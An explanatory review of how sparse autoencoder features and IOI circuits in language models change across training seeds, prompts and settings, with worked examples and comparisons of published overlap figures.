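# Seed dependence of sparse autoencoder features and circuits

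## What sparse autoencoders, circuits and reruns are

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings. Researchers mostly produce two kinds of explanation. One is a list of features, which are the concepts or properties of the input that the network represents. The other is a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for one behaviour. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a much simpler network trained on the original network's internal signals. They find circuits by altering those signals and recording how the original network's output changes.

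Training an SAE and finding a circuit both involve random draws and choices by the researcher. An SAE starts from random weights, and a circuit depends on which prompts the researcher tested. A seed is the number that fixes the random draws in a run. An explanation is seed-dependent to the extent that it changes when someone repeats the run with a new seed.

### Activations and the Mary and John task

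A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes at a given layer and token position. Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at each position through a set of neurons. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. It is far less capable than current models, but analyzing it takes little compute, and interpretability researchers still test their methods on it.

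Given the words "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI), and Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made it a standard test case in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a candidate next token before converting the scores into probabilities. The logit difference in this example is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the model ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

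The task remains popular for practical reasons. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which applies SAEs to it, lists several: the right answer is a single token, which makes scoring easy; the experimenter controls how the template varies; and results can be compared with earlier findings about the circuit.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Many neurons in a network are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so the simplest way to list the network's features, writing down what each neuron responds to, often fails. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give the example of a neuron in a vision model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in their own small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

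The leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. Suppose a network has to store five features in a vector of two numbers. If all five are active most of the time, the network keeps the two most important and drops the rest. If each is rarely active, it can store more than two, each with its own direction in the two-dimensional space. The directions overlap, so one active feature looks a little like several others, but this interference does little harm when features seldom occur together. In a large network with many rare features, a single neuron takes part in many directions and so appears to have many jobs.

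A neuron can come to respond to several features even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues work through a network with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron fires for only one feature and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it fires for two, so training favours the ambiguous neuron. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the field misread its classic examples of superposition. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a pole being one direction, positive or negative, of a neuron's activity) have one main job, but calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds up, it matters for seed dependence because neurons are part of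 the network, so an analysis built on them has no SAE seed to vary.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Most work since 2023 has taken the other road and looked for directions instead of neurons. The assumption is that an activation is roughly a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of feature directions, with only a few weights above zero at any one time. An SAE learns the directions and the weights together. The standard ReLU version, in the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, is

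$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $x$ is an activation of $d$ numbers. The encoder turns it into $z$, a list of $n$ numbers, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$. Each entry of $z$ belongs to one latent. A latent has an encoder vector (its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector (its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which is the direction it contributes to the output. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder adds the decoder vectors of the active latents, each multiplied by its latent's entry in $z$, to form the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The set of decoder vectors is the dictionary, and $n$ is its width.

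Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' strengths, and it pushes most latents towards zero. A TopK SAE enforces sparsity more directly by computing $z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}))$, which keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. Its loss is the reconstruction error alone.

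In this invented example, a TopK SAE with four latents and $k = 1$ reconstructs a two-dimensional activation. The encoder and decoder both use the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and $b_{\text{pre}}$ is (0.5, 0.5). For the activation (1.62, 2.16), subtracting $b_{\text{pre}}$ leaves (1.12, 1.66). The dot products of this with the encoder vectors are 1.12, 1.66, 2.00 and 0.10, and TopK keeps only the largest, 2.00. The decoder multiplies (0.6, 0.8) by 2.00 and adds $b_{\text{pre}}$ back, which gives (1.70, 2.10). The original activation minus this reconstruction is (−0.08, 0.06), so the squared error is 0.01.

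The first two latents, at strengths 1.12 and 1.66, would have rebuilt the same activation exactly. Only the limit of one active latent rules out that description, so the trained dictionary depends on the sparsity rule as well as on the activations. The choice between a penalty and a fixed $k$ also affects the latents' strengths. If a ReLU SAE described this activation with the third latent alone, at strength $z$, its loss would be $(2 - z)^2 + 0.01 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = 2 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the latent has strength 1.9 instead of 2.0. Gao and colleagues give this shrinkage as one reason to prefer TopK.

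Real SAEs are much larger. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. The weights begin as random numbers, and in Gao and colleagues' method the encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder. A different seed gives different initial weights, so gradient descent starts from a different point.

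A low loss does not guarantee that an SAE has learned a good dictionary. Researchers often report explained variance, the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures, but Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly and still have no meaningful structure. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to judge whether their SAE was working but found none satisfactory.

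Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use "latent" for the unit in the SAE and "feature" for the concept it may represent. To name the feature, a researcher or another language model reads texts on which the latent is active and writes a description. The automated interpretability score measures how well that description predicts where the latent is active on other texts. A high score does not show that the network uses the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), distinguishes between the recovery of a known structure, the quality of a description, faithfulness to the model's own computation, and usefulness for some task. An SAE can do well on one of these and badly on another.

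### How researchers find a circuit

An SAE describes what is present at one place in a network. To explain how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", a researcher also needs to know which parts of the network pass the relevant information along. Researchers usually start with the computational graph, in which the nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs and the edges are the connections between them. A circuit is a subgraph, a subset of these nodes and edges chosen because they produce the behaviour.

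The main experimental tool is activation patching, which uses two prompts. The clean prompt is the Mary and John sentence. The corrupted prompt has the same grammar but lacks the information that determines the answer. Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the shop, Sarah gave a drink to", where neither earlier name is the obvious continuation. The experimenter runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the clean prompt while swapping in the saved value at a single component. If the logit difference falls sharply, that component carries information the answer depends on.

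Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the score of a component $e$ as

$$S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}}) = Y(x, M_e(x_{\text{corr}})) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

where $Y$ is the output measure, $x$ the clean prompt, $x_{\text{corr}}$ the corrupted one, and $M_e$ the activation at $e$. If the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean run and 1.0 after the swap, to take invented numbers again, the score is −2.5. Many studies run the experiment in the opposite direction, putting clean activations into a corrupted run and measuring how much of the behaviour returns.

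Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, a refinement that replaces a head's activation only along chosen routes and so separates its direct effect from effects that pass through other heads. They found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. The main part of the circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use that signal to steer attention away from "John". Name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

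Some heads in the circuit pushed against the correct answer. Others, the backup name movers, copied the name only after the researchers had knocked out the regular name movers. The importance of a head can therefore depend on which other heads are intact during the test. The study also left the MLPs out of the circuit, although the model could no longer do the task once the researchers knocked out every MLP after the first layer. A circuit of attention heads is one description of the computation, at a level the analyst chose.

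Later researchers automated the search, mostly by scoring edges instead of heads. Exact patching takes two runs of the model for every edge and every prompt, which soon requires too much computation. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect by multiplying the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by the gradient, the rate at which the output measure changes with the activation. This treats the network as linear near the clean prompt. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) handles nonlinearity better by averaging the gradient over several steps between the clean and corrupted inputs.

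The researcher then averages each edge's score over a set of prompts and uses a selection rule, such as a cut-off on the score, to select the subgraph that forms the circuit. With a cut-off, a very small difference in score can decide whether an edge is included. This is one reason Méloux and colleagues treat a circuit as a statistical estimate rather than a direct reading of the model.

Researchers check a circuit by running it with the rest of the network patched and comparing its output with the full model's. The closeness of the two outputs is the circuit's faithfulness. To compare two circuits, researchers often use the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 60 have 140 distinct edges between them, so their Jaccard index is 60/140, or about 0.43.

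### The hope of a complete feature list

Part of the interest in features and circuits came from AI safety. Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, hoped to "identify and enumerate over all features" of a model. They could then try to show, for instance, that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits. They did not expect to prove a model safe by finding no feature for deception at all, since a model that represents the world has to represent deception too. Ruling out features for deceptive behaviour in a circuit requires a complete list of features and a reliable account of the circuit.

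In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described the aim as being able to claim that "a model will never lie". Machine learning normally measures average performance over a range of inputs, but this claim concerns the worst case, including inputs nobody has tried. With a complete set of features, someone checking the claim could at least go through them one by one. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative.

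The hope also rests on an assumption, which Paulo and Belrose spell out, that a network has one objective decomposition into features and that SAEs can find it. Whether a unique set exists even in principle is a theoretical question. In practice, if a second SAE trained on the same activations finds a real feature that the first one lacks, the first SAE's list was incomplete, and any safety check against that list missed the feature too. Agreement between the two SAEs would be weaker evidence of completeness than it sounds, since both could miss the same feature.

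Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from the goal of complete explanation. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by decomposing models into interpretable components, but had turned over the past year towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey cites urgency, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches less, and because recent cases of misbehaviour need investigation. Lindsey also cites the difficulty of reaching a complete account of a model's mechanisms. A year earlier, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described a similar change in their team at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, away from ambitious reverse-engineering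 and towards problems with measurable results.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder. One language model turns an activation into a written description, a second tries to rebuild the activation from that text, and the two are trained together. This method doesn't use a fixed dictionary, but it still relies on a trained interpreter, which might differ after another training run. An investigator who uses a model's activations to explain an incident also has reason to ask whether repeating the analysis would give the same explanation.

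### Five kinds of rerun

"We ran it again and got the same thing" can describe at least five different experiments.

| Rerun | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Same code and same seed | Nothing on purpose | Model, data, settings, random draws |
| New SAE seed on the same activations | The SAE's starting weights; in some studies also the order of the data | Model, activations, settings |
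| New prompts | The sample of inputs, or their wording | Model, method, settings |
| Other settings or another method | A choice the analyst made | Model, and usually the data |
| Newly trained model or another checkpoint | The weights of the network under study | The analysis, as far as possible |

A rerun with the same code and seed tests the software and the record-keeping. It should return the same output, apart from small numerical differences that some hardware introduces. A matching result does not show that a circuit is correct, because the rerun would reproduce a mistaken circuit too.

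Changing the SAE seed does not change the network under study. Paulo and Belrose train their SAEs on the same data in the same order and vary only the starting weights, so any disagreement between the SAEs comes from SAE training. If the seed also changes the order of the data, the study mixes two sources of variation. Latents have no natural order, so latent 500 in one SAE need not correspond to latent 500 in another, and researchers have to match latents by comparing their vectors.

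New prompts introduce sampling error. An edge's average score over a few hundred prompts is an estimate of its average over all prompts of that kind, so another few hundred will give a somewhat different figure. Méloux and colleagues measure this with the bootstrap, drawing 100 new datasets with replacement from their existing prompts and running the whole search on each. They also paraphrase the prompts, which is a harsher test. More prompts will shrink sampling error, but if the model handles two phrasings through different edges, adding prompts in only one phrasing won't reveal the difference.

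Changing the settings involves no random draw. For a circuit, the analyst may combine scores using the mean or the median, patch with a corrupted prompt or an average activation, score with EAP or EAP-IG, and keep more or fewer edges. For an SAE, the analyst chooses settings such as the width, the value of $k$ and the type of sparsity. A specification is one complete set of such choices. A circuit that appears under only one of several defensible specifications may reflect the analyst's choices as much as the model.

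Training the model again, or going back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of its weights from one point in training), changes the model being studied. Such reruns bear on what Olah calls universality, the recurrence of the same features and circuits across networks. If universality holds, work on one model would carry over to the next. Two models can solve the Mary and John task in different ways, in which case two different circuits are both correct. But a mismatch between models could also come from an unstable analysis, and the only way to tell is to repeat the analysis on one of the models first.

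## How many features return when a sparse autoencoder is retrained

Latents have no natural order, so researchers have to match the latents of two SAEs before counting the features they share. Paulo and Belrose give the example of randomly reordering the rows of a trained SAE's encoder matrix and rearranging the columns of its decoder matrix to match. The resulting SAE computes the same function and has the same features, but nearly every latent has a new number, so a comparison by number would find almost nothing in common. Published figures for the overlap between retrained SAEs range from 30% to 94%, and the studies differ in several ways, including how they match latents.

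### Measures of overlap

Most studies start from the cosine similarity of two decoder vectors,

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The usual cut-off for a match is 0.7. In 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 small's residual stream, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.15 with the closest of 32,768 other random directions, so 0.7 is far above that level of chance. It still leaves room for real differences. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, and only 49% (0.7 squared) of the squared length of each lies along the other.

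For each latent in one SAE, the simplest measure finds the nearest neighbour in the other, the latent with the highest cosine similarity. In this invented example, SAEs A and B have three latents each, and the entries are cosines between their decoder vectors.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

Every latent in A has a neighbour in B with a cosine above 0.7, so 3 of 3 count as matched by this measure. But A2 and A3 share the neighbour B3, and B2 is left without a partner. Matching from B to A instead gives 2 of 3, because the best cosine for B2 is 0.60.

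One-to-one matching gives every latent in A its own partner in B and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. Pairing A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3 gives 0.95 + 0.60 + 0.74 = 2.29. Swapping the partners of A2 and A3 gives 0.95 + 0.72 + 0.55 = 2.22, and none of the other four pairings exceeds 1.09. The method therefore chooses the first pairing, in which 2 of the 3 pairs have a similarity of at least 0.7.

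Real SAEs have far too many possible pairings to try one by one, so researchers use the Hungarian algorithm to find the best one. Its running time still grows with the cube of the width. In an early blog post on the work that became Paulo and Belrose's paper, their research group, EleutherAI, reported that matching two SAEs with 131,000 latents took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

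Paulo and Belrose apply a stricter rule. They run the algorithm once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. A latent counts as shared only if both runs give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. So the two latents must be active on similar inputs and add similar vectors to the reconstruction. If the encoder vectors of A3 and B3 had a cosine of 0.65, only 1 of the 3 latents in the example would count as shared.

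Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose an average instead of a count. Their pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) is

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos\left(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|$$

where $d_i$ and $d'_j$ are the decoder vectors of the two SAEs, $n$ is their width, and $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings. In the example it is 2.29/3, or 0.76. This is not the percentage of features that return. If every pair had a cosine of 0.69, the PW-MCC would be 0.69 and no pair would pass a cut-off of 0.7. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.38, the PW-MCC would again be 0.69, but half the pairs would pass. The absolute value also means that two vectors pointing in opposite directions count as a perfect match, even though latents that never go below zero would push the reconstruction opposite ways.

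Each measure can give a different impression, so it helps to have several for the same SAEs. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average nearest-neighbour cosine, the share of latents with a neighbour above 0.7, and the share that pass Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. It excludes latents whose encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.1 or less, most of which collapsed during training.

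### Where the 0.7 cut-off comes from

Researchers chose the 0.7 threshold by inspecting their own results. EleutherAI chose it because it excluded more than 99% of the latents for which the encoder and decoder matchings disagreed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) reached the same value by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error. On GPT-2 small, latents with no close counterpart (a cosine below 0.7) tended to reduce the error, so they carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. Latents above 0.7 tended to increase it, because the combined SAE represented the same thing twice. When they repeated the test on two SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B, the threshold was about 0.4. A cosine of 0.5 would thus suggest a new feature in GPT-2 small but a duplicate in Gemma 2 2B.

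A fixed cut-off can also fail to match latents that respond to the same thing. In one example from *Beyond SAEs* (2026), a latent's counterparts under two other seeds have decoder cosines of 0.65 and 0.79, so a cut-off of 0.7 would accept only the second, even though all three latents are most active in the same kind of context. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends adding an output test, which compares the effects of editing each latent's contribution, for instance by removing it. Studies could then report the number of matched pairs that pass this test alongside the number with a high decoder cosine.

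### Changing only the starting weights

In their main experiment, Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter language model. They used the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, the text collection Pythia was trained on. Every SAE received the same data in the same order, and only the random starting weights differed.

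The matched pairs fell into two groups, one with high cosine similarity and one with low. Latents in high-similarity pairs tended to be active in similar contexts and to have similar descriptions, while those in low-similarity pairs were usually unrelated. The Hungarian algorithm gives every latent a partner, so a latent with no real counterpart is matched with whichever latent is left. In the first version of the paper, Paulo and Belrose called these latents "orphans".

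Under the strict rule, 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared between two seeds, leaving about 19,000 in each SAE without a counterpart in the other. EleutherAI's earlier post reported 53% with what appear to be the same layer, width, number of tokens and matching rule. Neither the post nor the paper explains the difference, so 42% should not be taken as precise to within a few points.

Training more SAEs turned up counterparts for some of the remaining latents, but slowly. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs in total and matched all 36 pairs. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of reappearing in each new SAE, only about 1% (0.58 to the eighth power) would lack a counterpart after eight comparisons. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear, which is why *Unstable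 Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) estimates a separate probability for each one.

Paulo and Belrose also fitted a curve to the share of latents found in only one SAE as the number of seeds grew. A power law that levels off above zero fitted significantly better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that some latents would never have a counterpart no matter how many SAEs one trained. But nine seeds are few for that extrapolation, and the result holds only for this definition of a counterpart.

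How often a latent is active explains part of the difference. Over 10 million tokens, the most frequently active latents were ones with counterparts in all eight other SAEs, and the rarest were ones with none. However, many latents without a counterpart were active more often than the typical latent found under every seed. EleutherAI had interpreted this in its post as evidence of feature splitting or absorption. In splitting, a broad latent in a small SAE is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger SAE. In absorption, a general latent doesn't activate on some inputs that fit it because a more specific latent covers them. For example, a latent for words starting with L might not activate on "lion" because another latent already covers that word. If different seeds produced different absorptions, their dictionaries would differ.

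The later paper argues against absorption as the main cause, because absorption gets worse as an SAE trains for longer, while overlap between seeds improved. Paulo and Belrose also found no sign of absorption in their SAEs, although they note that researchers had mostly used the available test on the residual stream and not on MLPs. Their explanation is that the SAE training loss has many local optima, where small changes to the weights bring no improvement, and that different starting weights lead to different optima.

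### Width, sparsity, layer and model

The overlap was lower for Llama 3.1 8B, which is about 50 times the size of Pythia-160M. Two SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on one of its MLPs, shared only 30% of their features. This comparison changes both the model and the SAE width, but when Paulo and Belrose varied one setting at a time on Pythia-160M, wider SAEs also overlapped less. EleutherAI's post used a more lenient rule, which required only that the encoder and decoder matchings agree, whatever the cosine similarity. More than 30% of latents in a 131,000-latent SAE still failed this test.

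Paulo and Belrose write that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale", which is right about the percentage of latents that match between seeds. But the total number that match can still be much larger in a wider SAE. If, to take invented figures, 80% of latents matched at a width of 4,096 and 50% at 32,768, the number of matched latents would rise from about 3,300 to about 16,400. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) compared SAEs of different widths, trained on models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 latents had matches in all five of the larger sizes, up to 131,072. This study compared widths rather than seeds, but it suggests that wider SAEs keep many of the features found in smaller ones.

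Allowing more latents to be active at once also reduced the overlap on Pythia-160M. Overlap was similar across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. In GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small language model, SAEs trained on MLP outputs overlapped more than those trained on the residual stream, but in Pythia they did not.

### Interpretable features that another seed misses

Low overlap would matter less if the latents without counterparts were meaningless. To test whether they were, Paulo and Belrose had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, describe each latent in two of the SAEs from 40 examples of its activity. The model then used each description to distinguish 100 texts that activated the latent from 100 that did not. The descriptions scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and a quarter scored above 0.8.

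Latents that appeared under more seeds had descriptions that scored higher on average, but many latents found in only one SAE also had good descriptions. For example, one latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and a vague description about characters embedded in longer words, which scored 0.56. The description of another latent, for definite articles and other common words in legal text, scored 0.91. Its partner had a cosine similarity of 0.27 with it and responded to punctuation and short connecting words.

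Paulo and Belrose chose these examples for contrast, with a high score in the first SAE and a low score in the second, so the examples do not show how common such cases are. They also do not prove that the second SAE lost the information, since it might represent Supreme Court citations through several latents, none of them close to the original. Someone reading through the second dictionary would still find no individual latent with that description.

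Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of what the model uses. The experiment strongly supports the claim that the list is incomplete, at least for TopK SAEs of this size. The overlap figures do not measure how useful a given division is, which depends on the task.

### Why earlier GPT-2 studies found more agreement

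Two earlier studies found more similarity between seeds. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width on the residual stream of GPT-2 small and found that 94% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) also used the residual stream of GPT-2 small, and found that ordinary SAEs learned similar features under two seeds. Paulo and Belrose cite both papers for an overlap above 90%, although Braun and colleagues show the distribution of nearest-neighbour cosines without giving a percentage in the text.

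Paulo and Belrose suggest that the earlier SAEs agreed more because they were smaller and had a different architecture. Size can explain only part of the difference in agreement. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, and Braun and colleagues' SAEs each started with 46,080, compared with 32,768 in Paulo and Belrose's main experiment. However, in the layer Braun and colleagues studied most closely, only about 26,000 latents were still in use after training.

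Architecture is a better-supported explanation. Both GPT-2 studies used ReLU SAEs with a penalty on total activation. When Paulo and Belrose trained several kinds of SAE on GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs overlapped more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at comparable sparsity. Gated SAEs use one part of the encoder to determine whether a latent is active and another to set its strength. Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK may be less stable because its function is discontinuous, since a tiny change in the input can push one latent out of the top $k$ and bring in another. They did not test this explanation separately.

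The choice of matching method probably matters less than it did in the invented example. Both GPT-2 studies matched latents by nearest neighbour, which can count one latent twice. But when Paulo and Belrose replaced one-to-one matching with nearest neighbours on their own SAEs, the share of matched latents hardly changed, because most latents' nearest neighbour was also their one-to-one match. Double counting could be more common in the GPT-2 SAEs, since Braun and colleagues found tight clusters of similar decoder vectors in their ordinary SAEs. Leask and colleagues also compared only decoder vectors, which is an easier test to pass than one on both encoder and decoder. We would need to apply the strict rule to the same GPT-2 SAEs to know how many of the 94% would still match.

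Braun and colleagues also found that the similarity of features across seeds depends on the training objective. They trained "end-to-end" SAEs to preserve the language model's predictions rather than the activations at one layer. These SAEs learned quite different features from one seed to the next, even though their effect on the model's output was similar. When they added a term to the objective that kept the activations in later layers close to the originals, the features became similar across seeds again. Apparently, many dictionaries can produce nearly the same predictions, and requiring later activations to match as well rules out a good number of them.

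### The case that TopK features are consistent

Song and colleagues disagree with the pessimistic reading of these experiments. They argue that the right architecture and settings can produce high consistency, and that researchers should report consistency routinely. Besides tests on synthetic data, they trained seven kinds of SAE on language models. For Pythia-160M they used the residual stream after layer 8, a width of 16,384, 500 million tokens and three seeds. For Gemma-2-2B they used layer 12, a width of 65,536 and two seeds. The table gives the PW-MCC for five of the architectures.

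| Architecture | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard ReLU | 0.47 | 0.57 |

BatchTopK limits the total number of active latents across a batch, so some inputs can use more than others. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and sets the latent to zero when its activation is below that threshold.

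A PW-MCC of 0.82 is an average cosine, but other figures in the paper allow a rough estimate of how many matched pairs passed a cut-off of 0.7. For the TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, 13,640 of 16,383 pairs, or 83%, had a cosine above 0.58, so at most 83% passed 0.7. At least about 54% must have passed for the average to reach 0.82. That is still above Paulo and Belrose's 42%, so averaging instead of counting does not fully explain the disagreement. Song and colleagues' SAEs were also half as wide and used a different part of the network, and their measure ignores the encoder. Their SAEs were trained on far fewer tokens too, but by Paulo and Belrose's results this should have lowered the agreement.

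Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs, but Song and colleagues found the reverse on both models. One reason is that PW-MCC averages over the whole dictionary, including "dead" latents, which are almost never active. Dead latents learn little from the data, so there is no reason for them to resemble anything in another SAE. The standard ReLU SAEs on Pythia-160M had many more dead latents than the TopK SAEs. As an invented example, if 60% of an SAE's latents matched at an average of 0.72 and the other 40% were dead and matched at 0.10, the PW-MCC would be 0.47. Removing the dead latents first would raise it to 0.72.

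The two papers also compare architectures differently. Paulo and Belrose compare SAEs at similar sparsity. Song and colleagues tried six sparsity settings for each architecture and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, so their figures are best cases for consistency. On Pythia-160M, the best TopK setting was the smallest $k$ they tried, 20, and the best ReLU setting was the strongest penalty, so both architectures might have scored higher outside the tested range. The better score at small $k$ is consistent with Paulo and Belrose, who found less overlap as $k$ rose.

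Neither ranking can be taken as a general fact about the two architectures. The models differ, the treatment of dead latents differs, and the choice of sparsity differs. A fair comparison would apply the strict rule and PW-MCC to the same SAEs, with and without dead latents. The main results so far are these:

| Study | Model and site | SAE and width | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP | TopK, 32,768 | Strict rule at 0.7 | 42% |
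| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | TopK, 131,072 | Strict rule at 0.7 | 30% |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small, residual stream | ReLU, 768 to 98,304 | Nearest neighbour at 0.7, decoder only | 94% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | TopK, 16,384 | PW-MCC | 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | ReLU, 16,384 | PW-MCC | 0.47 |

Song and colleagues also checked whether latents with a high cosine have similar meanings. They generated descriptions for the latents in matched pairs and asked a language model to rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 1 to 10, averaging over 20 pairs in each range of cosines. The average was 1.7 for pairs with cosines around 0.1, and 8.3 for pairs above 0.58. This is good evidence that cosine tracks a similarity a reader would recognize, but the top range is too wide to show whether 0.7 is the right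 threshold.

As in Paulo and Belrose's experiment, rare features were less stable. In the TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, matched latents active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51. The average rose to 0.84 for those active between 54 and 1,200 times per million tokens, and to 0.96 for the 33 most frequently active.

### More data without new starting weights

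Longer training makes SAEs from different seeds more similar, which raises the question of how much data an SAE needs before its features settle. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They measured reconstruction by the loss recovered, which is how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the original activations. A value of 1 means the model predicts as well as it does with the original activations, and 0 means it predicts as badly as it does when they are replaced with zeros. The table shows their results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B.

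| Training tokens | Loss recovered, below the reference by | Encoder and decoder matchings agree | Also pass 0.7 on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.007 | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 0.002 | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 0.002 | 83.5% | 28.9% |

With 1% of the data, the SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but only about one latent in 50 passed the strict rule. Between 25 and 50 million tokens, the reconstruction gap did not change at this precision, while the share of strict matches rose by 12 percentage points. Someone who stopped training when reconstruction levelled off would have stopped while individual features were still changing. Other common tests, including automated interpretability scores, did not improve steadily with more data, so they would not have revealed this either.

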